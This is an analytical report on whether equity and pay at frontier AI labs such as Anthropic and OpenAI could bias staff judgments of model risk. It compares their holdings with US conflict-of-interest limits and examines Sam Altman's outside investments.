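# Equity stakes and compensation as influences on AI developers' risk judgments

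## What a financial stake is and how it could affect a judgment of risk

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They pay many of their staff partly in equity, which is ownership in the company held as shares, options or similar rights. Some of these staff also judge how dangerous the models are. Similar conflicts of interest have long existed in medicine and finance, where researchers have gathered considerable evidence on whether money changes what experts conclude. The evidence on AI is more recent and much more limited.

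Suppose an engineer holds most of her wealth in her lab's shares, and her manager asks her whether a newly trained model is safe to release. Saying yes would bring revenue closer and probably raise the share price, while saying no may delay the lab by months as competitors go ahead. Her answer is a risk judgment, an assessment of how likely and how bad the harms from an AI system are and whether building or releasing it is acceptable. It is hard to know whether she would have given the same answer without the shares.

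Labs do rely on answers like hers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined a real case in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research and development. The model had already reached the ceiling of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic based the argument mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Five of the 16 did not at first choose the lowest answer, "unlikely". Anthropic followed up with those five and reported that they had either had a different threshold in mind or lowered their estimate on reflection, although one of them never directly answered the question.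 METR thought that staff might feel more pressure to give a low-risk answer in a conversation than in a survey, but had no reason to believe that the pressure was strong here. It agreed, based on outside evidence, that the risk was very low. Its criticisms concerned the survey's size, wording and follow-up, and none of them is evidence that share ownership influenced an answer.

Anthropic still relied heavily on staff experience later in the year. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, it named its researchers' daily use of the model as the "most significant factor" in finding that the model could not substitute for them. An internal benchmark built from real engineering problems also supported the finding, and METR's separate tests were consistent with it.

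### Conflict of interest, bias, corruption and lying

The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. In *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (New England Journal of Medicine, 1993), the political theorist Dennis Thompson defined it as a set of conditions under which a secondary interest, such as financial gain, tends to unduly influence professional judgment about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. In 2009 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, adopted a close variant, which it explained in the National Academies chapter *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*. Under the committee's definition, the conditions need only create a risk of undue influence, so a conflict exists whether or not that influence occurs.

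Thompson (2004), in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine*, called secondary interests usually legitimate in themselves and sometimes a necessary part of professional practice. They include recognition, promotion and favours to friends as well as money. Rules focus on money because it is easier to measure and to regulate fairly, but the committee said this does not make money the most corrupting secondary interest.

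Applying the definition to a frontier lab takes an extra step because an AI engineer's duty to the public is not settled in the way a doctor's duty to patients is. Engineers have obligations to their employer, and no licensing body requires them to put anyone else first. But when a lab publishes a finding that a model is safe enough to release, few customers or officials can check it, so they have to rely on the people who made it. That reliance makes an accurate estimate of the danger the primary interest and the value of the shares a secondary one.

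A conflict of interest is a feature of a person's situation, whereas a judgment is biased if it leans further in one direction than the evidence warrants, whatever the cause. An engineer with a large holding may judge a model's risks soundly, and a colleague who owns no equity may be biased by loyalty or fear. Corruption means knowingly trading one's judgment for gain, and lying means asserting what one does not believe. Thompson (2009) argues in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* that once the prospect of stock options distorts a professional's judgment, it is no longer simply a conflict of interest but a different offence, which may be negligence, scientific misconduct or bribery.

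People who have told no lie and taken no bribe can still search for and weigh evidence in a way that favours the conclusion they want, usually without noticing. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. The Online Ethics Center's *Topics* page on conflicts of interest gives examples from research, where a scientist with a large financial interest may unwittingly skew the enrolment of trial subjects or even the reading of an objective measurement. Such bias can be a worse threat than deliberate misconduct, because the people who have it do not know that their behaviour has changed.

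It also explains why a sincere denial is weak evidence that money had no influence. Professionals who are told they have a conflict of interest often answer that money would never sway them. The Institute of Medicine committee replied that outsiders can rarely establish motives, and that a serious attempt would be intrusive. Thompson added that decision makers are not always fully aware of their own motives. Judging the decision instead of the finances, as some professionals ask, is also difficult, because most of the people a decision affects cannot judge it, and the experts who can may be able to do so only after the damage has happened. This is a serious limitation for a model whose possible harms have no precedent.

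National Academies guidance grades the severity of a conflict of interest by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. Influence becomes more likely as the interest grows relative to normal income in the profession, as the relationship gets longer and closer, and as the person has more discretion. The guidance's example of a significant interest is equity in a small biotechnology company, whose value can rise sharply or fall to nothing on the results of a clinical trial. The potential harm depends on what is at stake, how many people the decision affects, and whether anyone independent reviews it. By these criteria, an engineer with a say in releases can have a severe conflict, while a payroll employee with the same shares has almost none because she makes no such decisions. Outside review helps to the extent that the reviewer is free to disagree in public. METR reviewed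 the Opus 4.6 case under terms that gave Anthropic a veto over publication, which Anthropic did not use.

### The forms that equity takes

Salary depends least on any one decision. Employees receive it whether or not a particular model ships, although they lose it if the company fails or dismisses them. A share rises and falls with the company's value. A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike price, and gains value when the share price rises above it. According to Holloway's *Stock Options*, a guide to equity pay, the strike price must equal the share's market value on the day of the grant for the employee to receive the option tax-free. Such an option pays out only if the company grows in value after the grant.

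Fortune (2025) used the example of an employee with options on 100 shares at a strike price of $10. If the 100 shares are worth $2,000, she can buy them for $1,000 and gain $1,000. If the price falls below $10, she does not buy. The table extends the example and compares her with someone who paid $10 each for 100 ordinary shares.

| Share price later | Result for the owner of 100 shares | Result for the holder of 100 options |
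| --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | loses $1,000 | $0 |
| $5 | loses $500 | $0 |
| $20 | gains $1,000 | gains $1,000 |
| $40 | gains $3,000 | gains $3,000 |

Now suppose the price is $20, and the company can either keep it there or take a gamble that is equally likely to send it to $40 or to zero. The average price is $20 either way, so the shareholder gains nothing on average from the gamble. The option holder would exchange a sure $1,000 for an even chance of $3,000, which is worth $1,500 on average, so she, unlike the shareholder, has a reason to favor the gamble.

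This protection applies only below the strike price. As the share price falls from $20 to $10, the option holder loses as much as the shareholder, so an early employee with a strike price of a few cents owns something very close to ordinary shares. The imbalance between possible gains and losses is greatest for recent hires, whose strike price is near the current value. Shareholders' losses are limited too, because a holding cannot fall below zero. But a dangerous model could harm people who own no part of the company, and that harm could far exceed what the company is worth.

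For years, under its earlier structure, OpenAI offered staff profit participation units instead of the usual stock units and options, according to Sherwood News. These units were contractual claims on the future profits of its for-profit subsidiary, so investors would pay more for them when they expected OpenAI to earn more. Newer grants include restricted stock units, which are promises of a share once certain conditions are met, according to *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026), a marketing brochure from the wealth adviser Aspiriant.

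Employees come to own an equity grant gradually, on a vesting schedule, often after a cliff, which is the minimum service before any of it vests. On a four-year schedule with a one-year cliff, someone who resigns after eleven months keeps nothing, while someone who resigns after two years keeps half. Vested equity is also hard to sell while the company is private, so staff usually wait for a tender offer, an organised sale to investors or back to the company. Fortune (2024) reported that the Japanese group SoftBank planned to buy up to $1.6 billion of OpenAI stock at $210 a share in a tender offer. About 400 current and former employees stood to benefit, and only people who had received their units more than two years earlier could take part.

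A stock market listing makes it easier for insiders to sell their shares, but only after a delay. During a lock-up, they may not sell some or all of their shares, and most lock-ups last 180 days, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's page *Initial Public Offerings*. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a US company submits before offering shares to the public, in October 2026, so its staff may soon be waiting for a lock-up to end. The timing of a sale matters as well as the size of the stake. An engineer who expects to sell in the spring has a reason to care about any news that could move the price before then, whatever she thinks of the lab's prospects over ten years.

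### Belief, speech and action

Suppose the engineer approves the release. Her shares may have changed what she believes. She may have looked harder for flaws in a worrying test result than she would have in a reassuring one, and now sincerely think the danger is small. Or her shares may have changed only what she says. She might privately put the chance of serious harm at 10% but write "low" on the form because openly expressing doubt could lower the share price before the next tender. Her shares could also affect what she does, even if she believes the danger is considerable and tells everyone so. She might still vote for release, or stay in a job she has come to doubt until her next shares vest.

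A financial stake could affect what AI developers believe about risk, what they say about it, or how they act, and arguments about developers often confuse these effects. Someone who warns of catastrophe but keeps building the technology has not obviously let money change her beliefs, since believing in the danger goes against her financial interest. Money may have affected her conduct, or she may think that a careful lab at the front is better than a careless one. The effects also need different remedies. An anonymous survey protects people who are afraid to speak, but it doesn't help if money has already changed someone's sincere opinion.

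### Influence or selection

Shareholding staff may also be optimistic about risk because of who chose to join the company, rather than because of their shares. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, half of whom think advanced AI fairly safe and half of whom think it very dangerous. If a lab recruits 40 from the first group and 10 from the second, four in five of its staff will think AI fairly safe, though nobody has changed their mind. Equity can strengthen this sorting, because someone who expects the company to prosper without disaster will value its shares more highly, accept more of her pay in shares and sell fewer of them later. The largest shareholders could then be the most optimistic even if money had no influence on anyone's opinion.

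Selection can also run the other way. Some people join a lab because AI frightens them and they want to make it safer. If enough of them do, a comparison between staff and outsiders could show no difference in how worried they are, even if owning shares had made all the staff less worried.

Selection is still a concern, because a lab that recruits optimists will produce optimistic risk judgments. Making staff sell their shares would not solve this, since it would not change their opinions, but bringing in assessors with other views might help.

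Jerome Kassirer, a former editor of the New England Journal of Medicine, told The Carlat Report that the journal once ran a piece whose authors judged diet pills less risky than remaining obese. One author turned out to be a consultant to the company that made the diet pill Redux. Kassirer said that even a reader who knows of such a tie does not know how to interpret the text. The company may have shaped the author's opinion, or it may have hired someone who already held it.

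To tell these apart, an investigator needs stakes that don't depend on what people already think. The cleanest method is to randomly assign who profits from which answer. If the people who profit from the answer "safe" give lower estimates of danger than the others, the investigator can check whether the gap remains when everyone answers in private and is rewarded for accuracy. The money has changed what people believe if the gap remains, and only what they say if it disappears.

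Outside the laboratory, a difference between people's anonymous and public answers, or a change of tone after someone sells their stake or leaves, suggests that the stake affects what people say. Departures are a rough test, because people who leave also lose colleagues and inside information, and may have had other reasons for keeping quiet. Who asks the questions also matters. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, discusses staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work and suggests that, ideally, a third party should survey or interview employees and leaders. The same arrangement would suit questions about risk.

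To test whether a stake changes how people act, researchers need evidence from decisions such as votes, releases, delays and resignations. They can compare people who have similar information but different holdings, or one person's choices before and after a vesting date. To test for selection, they need to know what people thought before they had a stake. If future employees were already more optimistic than the people who turned the lab down, and didn't become more optimistic as their holdings grew, selection explains the difference.

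Frontier labs don't assign shares at random, so most of the available evidence comes from other fields. Experimenters can assign stakes at random, but the stakes are usually small. Drug advisers and guideline panelists with industry ties vote on real decisions with large consequences, but companies choose their consultants, so the ties are not random. Research on industry-funded trials and payments to doctors covers far more cases but has the same weakness. Researchers can check the forecasts of credit raters and stock analysts against later defaults and earnings, which is rarely possible in this subject. Studies of stock pay and product safety in ordinary companies involve the stakes most similar in form to those of AI developers. The evidence on AI developers themselves consists of surveys, public statements and resignations, and people outside the labs know both what a developer owns and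 what they thought before they owned it in very few cases.

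## What staff and founders of AI labs hold, and how it compares with conflict-of-interest limits

Anthropic has the best-documented staff holdings of any frontier lab, because a company that sells shares to the public in the United States must disclose how many options and stock units are outstanding. Anthropic filed its first prospectus on 26 October 2026, set an offer price of $83 a share on 18 November (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026), and began trading on Nasdaq the next day. OpenAI is still private, so most of what outsiders know about its staff's holdings comes from occasional share sales and figures it gave investors. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI pay their researchers in shares of much larger companies, which do not publish what those researchers hold.

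### Anthropic

*The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Anthropic's amended prospectus listed about 1.8 billion employee stock options, with an average strike price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other awards. At the offer price of $83, the average option was worth $80.09 after subtracting the strike price, so the options were worth about $144 billion and the other awards about $91 billion. Anthropic had around 5,300 employees at the end of September, so the $235 billion total averages about $44 million per employee.

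A more exact estimate comes from Anthropic's final prospectus, which listed 1,774,342,693 options and 1,026,660,010 restricted stock units. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) multiplied the combined total by the IPO price of $83 to reach the figure in its title. Employees would have to pay about $5.2 billion to exercise the options, which leaves $227 billion, or an average of $42.9 million per employee.

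The average strike price is so low that most of these options behave like ordinary shares. The share price would have to fall more than 96% from $83 before the average option became worthless.

The mean of $42.9 million is a poor guide to what any one employee owns. The total includes $85 billion of stock units, none of which had vested by 19 November. These are closer to a reward for staying than to present wealth, though they still tie an employee's future income to the share price. Some of the options may belong to people who have left Anthropic and are not among the 5,300. The pool also leaves out shares that employees already own outright, for instance from options they exercised years ago. The mean for current staff could therefore be somewhat higher or lower.

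A bigger problem is that a few people hold very large amounts. Cameron cites model-based estimates from Hill.com that up to 2,800 employees had more than $10 million after the first day of trading, and that 600 early employees had more than $100 million. Hill.com also estimated that nearly every employee had become a millionaire. If all 2,800 still worked at Anthropic, they would be 53% of the staff, and the median holding would be slightly above $10 million. But 2,800 is an upper estimate and may include former staff. If the group has just 150 fewer current employees, the median drops to $10 million or less. The median seems most likely to be between several million dollars and about $10 million, which is less than a quarter of the mean.

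A hypothetical distribution shows how the two figures can both be true. Suppose 600 people hold an average of $250 million each, another 2,200 average $30 million, and the other 2,500 average $6 million. The total is $231 billion and the mean is nearly $44 million, but the median could be little more than $10 million. The top 600 hold about 65% of the total. Early and senior employees are likely to hold the most and to have the most say over whether to release a model, so the mean may understate the holdings of the people whose risk judgments matter most.

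Cameron put the fortune of each of Anthropic's seven founders at more than $20 billion after the first day of trading. *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, each sold more than $280 million of stock in the offering. That is enough to make a family rich whatever happens to the company, but it is about 1.4% of $20 billion, so almost all of their wealth still depends on the share price.

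The founders' formal control does not depend on how many shares they keep. Anthropic created a special share that gives a company organised by the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders, with no claim on profits. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic intends the trustees to be "financially disinterested", but this arrangement does not restrict the holdings of the executives and researchers who assess the models.

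Most staff could sell only 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, as Dina reported in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (2026). Someone with $10 million in shares could sell about $1 million worth and would still have $9 million at stake.

Many of Anthropic's staff had already passed up an earlier chance to sell, in a tender offer in the spring of 2026 where buyers wanted more shares than staff would sell. They did well by waiting, since a private funding round in May valued the company at $965 billion and the offer price in November valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Their reluctance to sell suggests that they expected the price to rise, which fits the idea that people who believe in a company end up holding more of it. But it is weak evidence about their views on danger, because an employee may think that advanced AI is very risky and still expect Anthropic's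 shares to go up. Tax or a plan to give the shares away could also be a reason to wait.

#### What Anthropic was worth, and when

News reports gave very different values for Anthropic on its first day of public trading. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) is consistent with the closing value of $1.27 trillion that Cameron gave. But the company was supposedly worth $1.5 trillion the evening before, when its share price was lower, and briefly more than $2 trillion during the day.

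The reports use different share counts. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (Inquisitr, 2026) describes the $1.5 trillion as a fully diluted value, which includes shares that people have a right to receive but that do not exist yet, such as those behind employee options. At $83 a share, that value implies about 18 billion shares. *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price* (Faisal, 2026) gives a value of $999.5 billion at $75.61 a share, which implies a narrower count of about 13.2 billion. Employee awards account for 2.8 billion of the difference, and the rest must be other shares that the narrower count leaves out.

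At the first day's closing price of $97.17, Anthropic was worth $1.27 trillion on the narrower share count and about $1.75 trillion fully diluted. The $2 trillion figure is a fully diluted value at the day's highest prices, so it is not comparable with the $1.27 trillion. The choice of count does not affect an employee's wealth, which depends on the share price.

The share price moved a great deal in the next two weeks. It closed below $83 for the first time on 24 November. By 30 November it had recovered to close at $106.45, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). On the morning of 4 December it reached a record $124.17 and then dropped, according to *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026) in 每日经济新闻, a Chinese business daily. The table applies these prices to the awards in the final prospectus, after subtracting the cost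 of exercising the options.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Value of staff awards | Mean per employee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 November, offer price | $83.00 | $227 billion | $42.9 million |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $267 billion | $50.4 million |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | $224 billion | $42.3 million |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | $293 billion | $55.3 million |
| 4 December, 9:47 a.m. | $114.44 | $315 billion | $59.5 million |

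The value of the average employee's awards rose by about $17 million between 24 November and 4 December. Each $1 change in the share price changes that value by about $528,000, so news that moves the price by a few per cent can be worth more to an employee than a year's salary.

According to EconoTimes, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue growth, and disclosed that work on safeguards against model theft had delayed frontier training by more than a month. The company has also committed to spending $900.9 billion on infrastructure, which will be hard to pay for unless revenue keeps growing quickly. At about $83 a share, investors were paying roughly 40 times the past year's sales, according to Dina, so most of the share price depends on what Anthropic may earn from models it has not yet released.

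Still, caution does not always cost shareholders money. The shares rose 15.9% on 30 November while people were debating proposals to slow some AI development, and a serious accident could lower the share price far more than a delay would. Owning shares gives staff a financial reason to prevent such an accident, but much less reason to prevent harms that fall mainly on other people.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's staff used to hold profit participation units with capped returns. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and in 2019 it set up its for-profit subsidiary as a "capped-profit" company, in which any returns to investors and employees above a limit would go to the non-profit. The limit for the first investors was 100 times what they had put in.

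In principle, a cap on returns weakens the incentive to gamble, because someone who has reached it, unlike an ordinary shareholder, gains nothing from further profit. But a cap as high as 100 times the original stake has little effect on anyone still far below it.

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit documents allowed the company to cancel the vested units of departing employees who refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI removed the provision after journalists reported it, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never used it. An employee who knew of the provision had a reason to keep quiet about risk even if she thought her words would not affect the company's value.

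In October 2025 OpenAI completed a restructuring that turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap on returns. The profit participation units became shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%. Current and former staff and the other investors held the remaining 47%. Altman had no direct equity.

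Staff sold $6.6 billion of stock in a tender offer the same month, at a price that valued OpenAI at $500 billion. More than 600 current and former employees took part, so the average sale was at most about $11 million. About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, which made up about a third of the total, and the others averaged roughly $8 million. The SoftBank tender a year earlier was less than a quarter as large.

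These sales only partly show what OpenAI's staff own. Recent hires had little or nothing they could sell, so the 600 sellers were mostly longer-serving employees. The sales also don't show how much stock each seller kept. One of the 75 might have sold nearly everything, while another might still have had hundreds of millions of dollars in stock. In 2026, OpenAI also let staff sell stock through a buyback.

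Stock pay at OpenAI averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. This figure is not directly comparable with the $42.9 million at Anthropic, because it covers one year of new pay, while the Anthropic figure is the value of awards that built up over several years and then rose in price. Four years of stock pay at OpenAI's 2025 rate would come to $6 million before any change in the share price. This average also covers both senior researchers and office staff, whose grants probably differ many times over.

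The largest known individual stake belongs to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder. It was worth nearly $30 billion in 2026, while each Anthropic founder's stake had passed $20 billion by the end of that company's first day of trading. OpenAI's shares have no public market, so the value of Brockman's stake is based on what investors paid in private deals, and he could not have sold all of it at that price.

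*Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to go public in 2027. OpenAI's prospectus would then have to show staff options and stock units in the same way as Anthropic's, which would allow a direct comparison of the two companies.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

A researcher at Google DeepMind receives stock in Alphabet, Google's parent company, which earns most of its revenue from advertising. Her shares may be worth as much as those of a researcher at Anthropic, but they depend less on any one AI model. If AI accounted for a fifth of Alphabet's value and bad news halved the value of the AI business, Alphabet's shares would fall by about 10%. A researcher with $5 million in stock would lose $500,000, compared with $2.5 million at a company that only does AI.

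The difference is probably smaller than in this example. Investors also expect AI to affect Alphabet's search and cloud businesses, so news about a model can move the share price more than the model's revenue alone would. Alphabet also owns about 14% of Anthropic, as Dina notes, so DeepMind's staff have a small financial interest in a rival's success. And a researcher's bonus, promotion and the size of her next grant may depend on the AI work even when the share price barely does.

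Meta also makes nearly all of its money from advertising, which dilutes the link between AI and its share price. But in 2025 it reportedly offered a small number of AI researchers pay packages worth more than $100 million over several years, with much of the pay in stock, so even a diluted link involves a lot of money. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, owns about 13% of the company and controls most of the votes, so he has both the final say over its AI models and by far the most to gain or lose.

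Elon Musk's AI company xAI became part of his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, and SpaceX listed its shares in June. The holdings of xAI's staff now depend on rockets and satellite internet as well as on AI, which weakens the connection between the share price and a judgment about any one model. The share price is still volatile. It fell below the offer price about a month after the listing, and on 5 August it dropped by nearly 13% soon after the market opened, which erased $210 billion of market value, according to 每日经济新闻.

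### The limits that other fields use

US rules for health research, the civil service, the courts and auditing all specify how large a financial interest someone can have before they must declare it or step aside. These limits are very small compared with the holdings at AI labs.

Researchers who receive grants from the US Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health, must disclose "significant" financial interests to their university or institute. Under 42 CFR 50.603, an interest in a publicly traded company is significant if the value of the researcher's shares plus what the company paid her over the past twelve months exceeds $5,000. Holdings of her spouse and dependent children count too. Any equity in a private company is significant. After disclosure, the institution decides whether the interest could directly and significantly affect the research and, if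 so, how to manage it, for example by having someone independent check the data or by asking her to sell.

Federal employees face a stricter rule. Criminal law forbids them to take part in official matters that affect their own finances, though a regulation, 5 CFR 2640.202, exempts small holdings in publicly traded companies. An employee can work on a matter that involves specific parties, such as a contract or an investigation, if her family holds no more than $15,000 in total in the companies concerned. For matters of general policy, the limits are $25,000 in any one affected company and $50,000 in all of them together. Above these limits, she must stay out of the matter, sell the shares or get a waiver. Shares in a private company such as OpenAI are not exempt at any value.

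Outside experts who advise the Food and Drug Administration on new medicines usually count as temporary federal employees, so the same criminal law applies to them. The agency can grant a waiver to an adviser whose expertise it needs. Under its 2008 guidance, it would generally not grant a waiver if the adviser's combined conflicting interests exceeded $50,000.

Under 28 USC 455, a federal judge must withdraw from a case if she knows that she, her spouse or a minor child living with her has a financial interest in one of the parties. The statute defines a financial interest as ownership "however small", and the parties cannot agree to let her stay. A judge who owns a single Anthropic share could not hear a lawsuit against Anthropic, although a stake in a mutual fund that holds Anthropic shares would not normally disqualify her.

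The rule for auditors is just as strict. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation S-X, an accounting firm is not independent if the firm, a member of the audit team or someone in that person's immediate family has any direct investment in the company it audits. The ban also covers people who supervise the audit and other partners in the lead partner's office.

The next table shows stakes at Anthropic and OpenAI divided by each of the three limits set in dollars. It treats all the stakes as if they were publicly traded shares. The table omits judges and auditors because their limit is zero, which any stake in the table would exceed.

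| Stake | Value and date | Multiple of $5,000 (health research grants) | Multiple of $15,000 (federal employees) | Multiple of $50,000 (FDA advisers) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, average stock pay for one year | $1.5 million, 2025 | 300 | 100 | 30 |
| Anthropic, rough upper estimate of the median | $10 million, 19 November 2026 | 2,000 | 670 | 200 |
| OpenAI, most that one person could sell in the tender | $30 million, October 2025 | 6,000 | 2,000 | 600 |
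| Anthropic, mean award per employee | $42.9 million, 18 November 2026 | 8,600 | 2,900 | 860 |
| Anthropic, one founder | over $20 billion, 19 November 2026 | over 4 million | over 1.3 million | over 400,000 |
| OpenAI, Greg Brockman | nearly $30 billion, 2026 | nearly 6 million | nearly 2 million | nearly 600,000 |

Uncertainty about the exact holdings makes little difference to this comparison. If the median holding at Anthropic were $2 million instead of $10 million, it would still be 400 times the $5,000 conflict-of-interest limit for research grants. A one-cent rise in Anthropic's share price adds about $5,300 to the value of the average employee's awards, which is more than that limit.

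The ratios do not show how biased anybody is. The $5,000 threshold determines when a researcher has to disclose a financial interest, and nobody set it by measuring where bias begins. The Public Health Service used $10,000 until it revised its rules in 2011, but researchers had not become easier to influence. A federal employee may hold more when she works on general policy than when she works on a contract, mainly because a general policy affects any one company less directly. Judges have a limit of zero partly because a fixed rule is easy to apply and protects public trust in the courts, even though one share is very unlikely to change a verdict.

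A stake 8,600 times as large does not necessarily have 8,600 times the effect. The influence of money could level off after the first few thousand dollars or keep growing, and a sum that would tempt one person may mean nothing to someone who already has $40 million. The table does show that regulators in several fields thought much smaller interests worth declaring or avoiding. Anyone who considers those rules sensible has reason to treat the holdings at AI labs as a serious conflict of interest, whether or not they have affected any decision.

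An important objection to the comparison is that all of these rules apply to people who are supposed to judge a product or a dispute from outside, while AI developers make the product. No one expects an engineer at a car company to give up her shares before she works on the brakes. Drug companies also pay their scientists in stock, and those scientists design trials and interpret the results.

The rules treat employees' stakes in their own company differently from outsiders' stakes. The definition of a significant interest in 42 CFR 50.603 excludes shares that a researcher owns in her own institution if it is a for-profit company, so an Anthropic employee working on a government health grant to Anthropic would not have to report her Anthropic shares under that rule. When a drug company applies for approval of a medicine, 21 CFR part 54 requires it to disclose the financial interests of the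 outside doctors who ran its trials, including any holding above $50,000 in the company if it is publicly traded. For doctors on its own staff, the company only has to state that they are employees, which makes their interest obvious to the regulator, who can allow for it.

This exemption is easier to defend when someone without a stake makes the final decision. A drug company's scientists may be optimistic about a new medicine, but the company cannot sell it until the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed the evidence. An AI lab's own staff often make the last assessment before a model's release, and outside evaluators usually have no power to block the release. These staff do the work that a regulator's reviewers do for medicines, so the limits for outside judges become a more reasonable comparison. Those limits are less relevant to the many employees who build or sell models but do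 not help decide whether they are safe.

The public also still has limited information about who owns what. Now that Anthropic is listed, its directors and senior executives must report their holdings and, within two business days, most purchases and sales, but the researchers below them do not have to. The prospectus gives total numbers of equity awards but not how they are divided among employees, so an outsider who reads a safety assessment by Anthropic's staff cannot find out how much stock the people who worked on it hold.

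## Outside investments and indirect interests of AI executives

Sam Altman runs OpenAI but doesn't directly own any of its shares. *The Opaque Investment Empire Making OpenAI's Sam Altman Rich* (Jin, Dotan and Hagey, 2024) reports that he has said he doesn't want the seductions of wealth to corrupt the safe development of AI. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that Altman held no profit participation units either, and OpenAI paid him a salary of $66,000 that year. But an executive who owns parts of the companies that sell a lab electricity, chips and data can gain from the lab's growth without owning any of the lab. Jin and colleagues counted more than 400 companies in Altman's portfolio, which they valued at $2.8 billion.

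Altman also has an indirect interest in OpenAI itself through Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that he confirmed this in court in May 2026. According to Tech Brew, opposing counsel suggested that he had misled the US Senate in 2023 by testifying that he had no equity in OpenAI. An interest held through a fund rises and falls with OpenAI's value just as a share does, so its importance depends mainly on its size. That size is much less well documented than his stakes in OpenAI's business partners.

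An executive can gain from a deal even if the lab never pays for anything. Suppose he owns a third of a power company worth $3 billion, and his lab signs an option to buy its electricity in ten years. If investors take the contract as a sign of future demand and value the company at $6 billion, his stake rises in value by $1 billion, though the lab has spent nothing.

### Altman's stakes in OpenAI's business partners

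The best evidence on Altman's holdings comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, xAI. Musk accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of enriching themselves by turning a charity into a business. At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo showed a document listing Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The holdings were worth more than $2 billion in total at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). The table covers five of the nine companies.

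| Company | Altman's stake at the end of 2025 | Business with OpenAI | Altman's part in the deal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helion, fusion power | about $1.7 billion | agreements on future electricity, 2024 and 2026 | raised the idea with OpenAI's board in 2022, and says he was recused from the 2024 deal "on both sides" |
| Stripe, payments | $633 million | payment services | general testimony that he recused himself from key discussions |
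| Retro Biosciences, anti-ageing medicine | $258 million | research partnership | the same general testimony |
| Cerebras, AI chips | $3.2 million | purchase of computing worth at least $10 billion | the same general testimony |
| Reddit, social media | none left (over $600 million at its 2024 listing) | $200 million data deal, 2024 | took part in the negotiations, and says the board approved the final terms |

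The other four companies are the software maker Degree, the device maker Humane, the drug developer Formation Bio and a small AI company called Software Applications. Altman's brother Jack co-founded Degree, which does business as Lattice. OpenAI bought Software Applications in October 2025. It announced at the time that a fund associated with Altman held a passive stake in the company and that independent board committees had approved the purchase.

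Helion makes up about two-thirds of the value in the table. Altman testified that he owns roughly a third of the company, GeekWire reported. He became its chairman in 2015 and invested $375 million of his own money in 2021. Helion has no revenue, and OpenAI has never received power from it. Altman said the 2024 agreement gave OpenAI the opportunity to buy power later.

The most contested proposal was for OpenAI to invest in Helion directly. In a letter to Altman, the House Oversight Committee (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that he had proposed an investment of about $500 million at a valuation of roughly $35 billion. Helion's previous valuation was $5.4 billion, so his stake would have grown from $1.65 billion to about $10 billion on paper. Each dollar OpenAI invested would have added about $17 to the value of his stake, though a lower valuation in a later funding round would have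 reduced that gain.

OpenAI refused to invest in Helion. According to Shopifreaks' *A WSJ report finds Sam Altman sought OpenAI investment* (2026), OpenAI did sign a deal for the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035, about the output of 50 large nuclear reactors, and Helion used the deal to attract other investors. Altman left Helion's board in March 2026, the month of the second agreement. He testified that he knew of this agreement but not its details.

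Mathur (2026) reported in *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round* that a June round led by Thrive Capital, also a major investor in OpenAI, valued Helion at $15.5 billion. The same month, the Wall Street Journal published a longer investigation of Altman's portfolio. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 summarised it in an openly hostile piece about Altman, *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026). By this account, the Journal identified more than 80 companies, concentrated in computing, energy and biomedicine, and at least ten had deals or were in talks with OpenAI. It put Altman's Helion stake at $4.1 billion or more. This is plausible, since a 30% stake would be worth about $4.7 billion before allowing for the new shares.

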